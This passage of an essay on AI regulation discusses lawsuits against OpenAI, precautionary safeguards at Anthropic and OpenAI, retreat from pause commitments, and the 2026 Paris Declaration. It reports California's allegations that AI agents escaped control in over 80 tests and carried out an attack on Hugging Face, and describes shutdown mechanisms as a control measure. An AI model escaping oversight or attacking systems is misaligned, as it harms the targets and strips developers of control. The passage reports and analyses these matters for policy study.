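A state can sue an AI company after it releases a product, even if no rule required the company to get permission first. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT. The state relied on consumer law, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026), most of which are far older than AI.

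California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards while testing models it knew to be dangerous, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

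According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, and the state accuses it of withholding details of the rest. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesman, who replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

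The fines would be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would total $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both. More important, the state wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and wants a court to order the company to change how it tests models. The order would apply to future testing, because nuisance law lets a judge end a continuing danger to the public as well as punish past conduct. A suit over observed harm can therefore lead to a precautionary measure, though only for one company and after a long delay.

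A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over evidence it would not volunteer. But the state cites OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, some nearly a decade old, as a sign that the company knew the danger. That gives other companies another reason to put less in writing. Suing after the harm also does not protect against ruin in Taleb and colleagues' sense.

### When a company "cannot rule out" a danger

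Some of the clearest precautionary decisions so far have come from companies. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this ability in every earlier model. It could not do so for Claude Opus 4, so it applied the protections without having established that the model had the ability. In one small trial, volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 per cent.

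OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI's threshold for stronger safeguards is that a system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It wrote that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent had reached this threshold, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". Both companies still released their products, with added filters and monitoring aimed at dangerous biological requests.

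The standard moves the burden of proof to the developer, who must rule the danger out. Suppose a company will add safeguards if a model triples volunteers' chance of completing a dangerous task. A trial finds that the model doubles the chance, but with so few volunteers that the true factor could be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.4. A company that waited for proof of tripling would release the model without safeguards, while one that had to rule out tripling would add them. If a larger trial narrowed the range to between 1.7 and 2.4, the company could remove the safeguards. Developers who want fewer safeguards therefore have a reason to run better tests.

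This standard works here because the response was mild. Filters on a narrow set of topics inconvenience some biologists, but most users never notice them. If the response were to withhold the model altogether, the standard would be close to the Wingspread statement, because no developer can rule out every way of misusing a general-purpose system.

Companies have kept their mild measures more readily than their drastic ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied their biological safeguards to further models later in 2025. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, including a 2023 promise to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of development. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its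 requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

A voluntary commitment is least reliable when a developer has the most to lose by keeping it. SB 53 helps only a little. It can penalise a large developer for breaking its published framework, but the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### The Paris Declaration

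Governments and companies made three new joint commitments in Paris on 9 November 2026, listed in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They accept responsibility according to their role. For developers, this includes following safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, with independent evaluation. The signatories will also share information about incidents and build early-warning systems.

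Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown promise goes further than rules that begin when a product reaches the market, and it directly addresses the circumstances of the summer's attacks. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The incidents to be shared include "material precursor signals of serious harm", so signatories would report some warning signs before anyone is hurt. SB 53 mostly does not require such reports.

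The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties, and it specifies no finding that would oblige a developer to use its shutdown mechanism. On several points the signatories agree only to consider questions, such as whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Common tests and a shared format for results would still help regulators compare models from different companies, just as Esmer and Ozel want them to compare harms.

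Nine governments signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.
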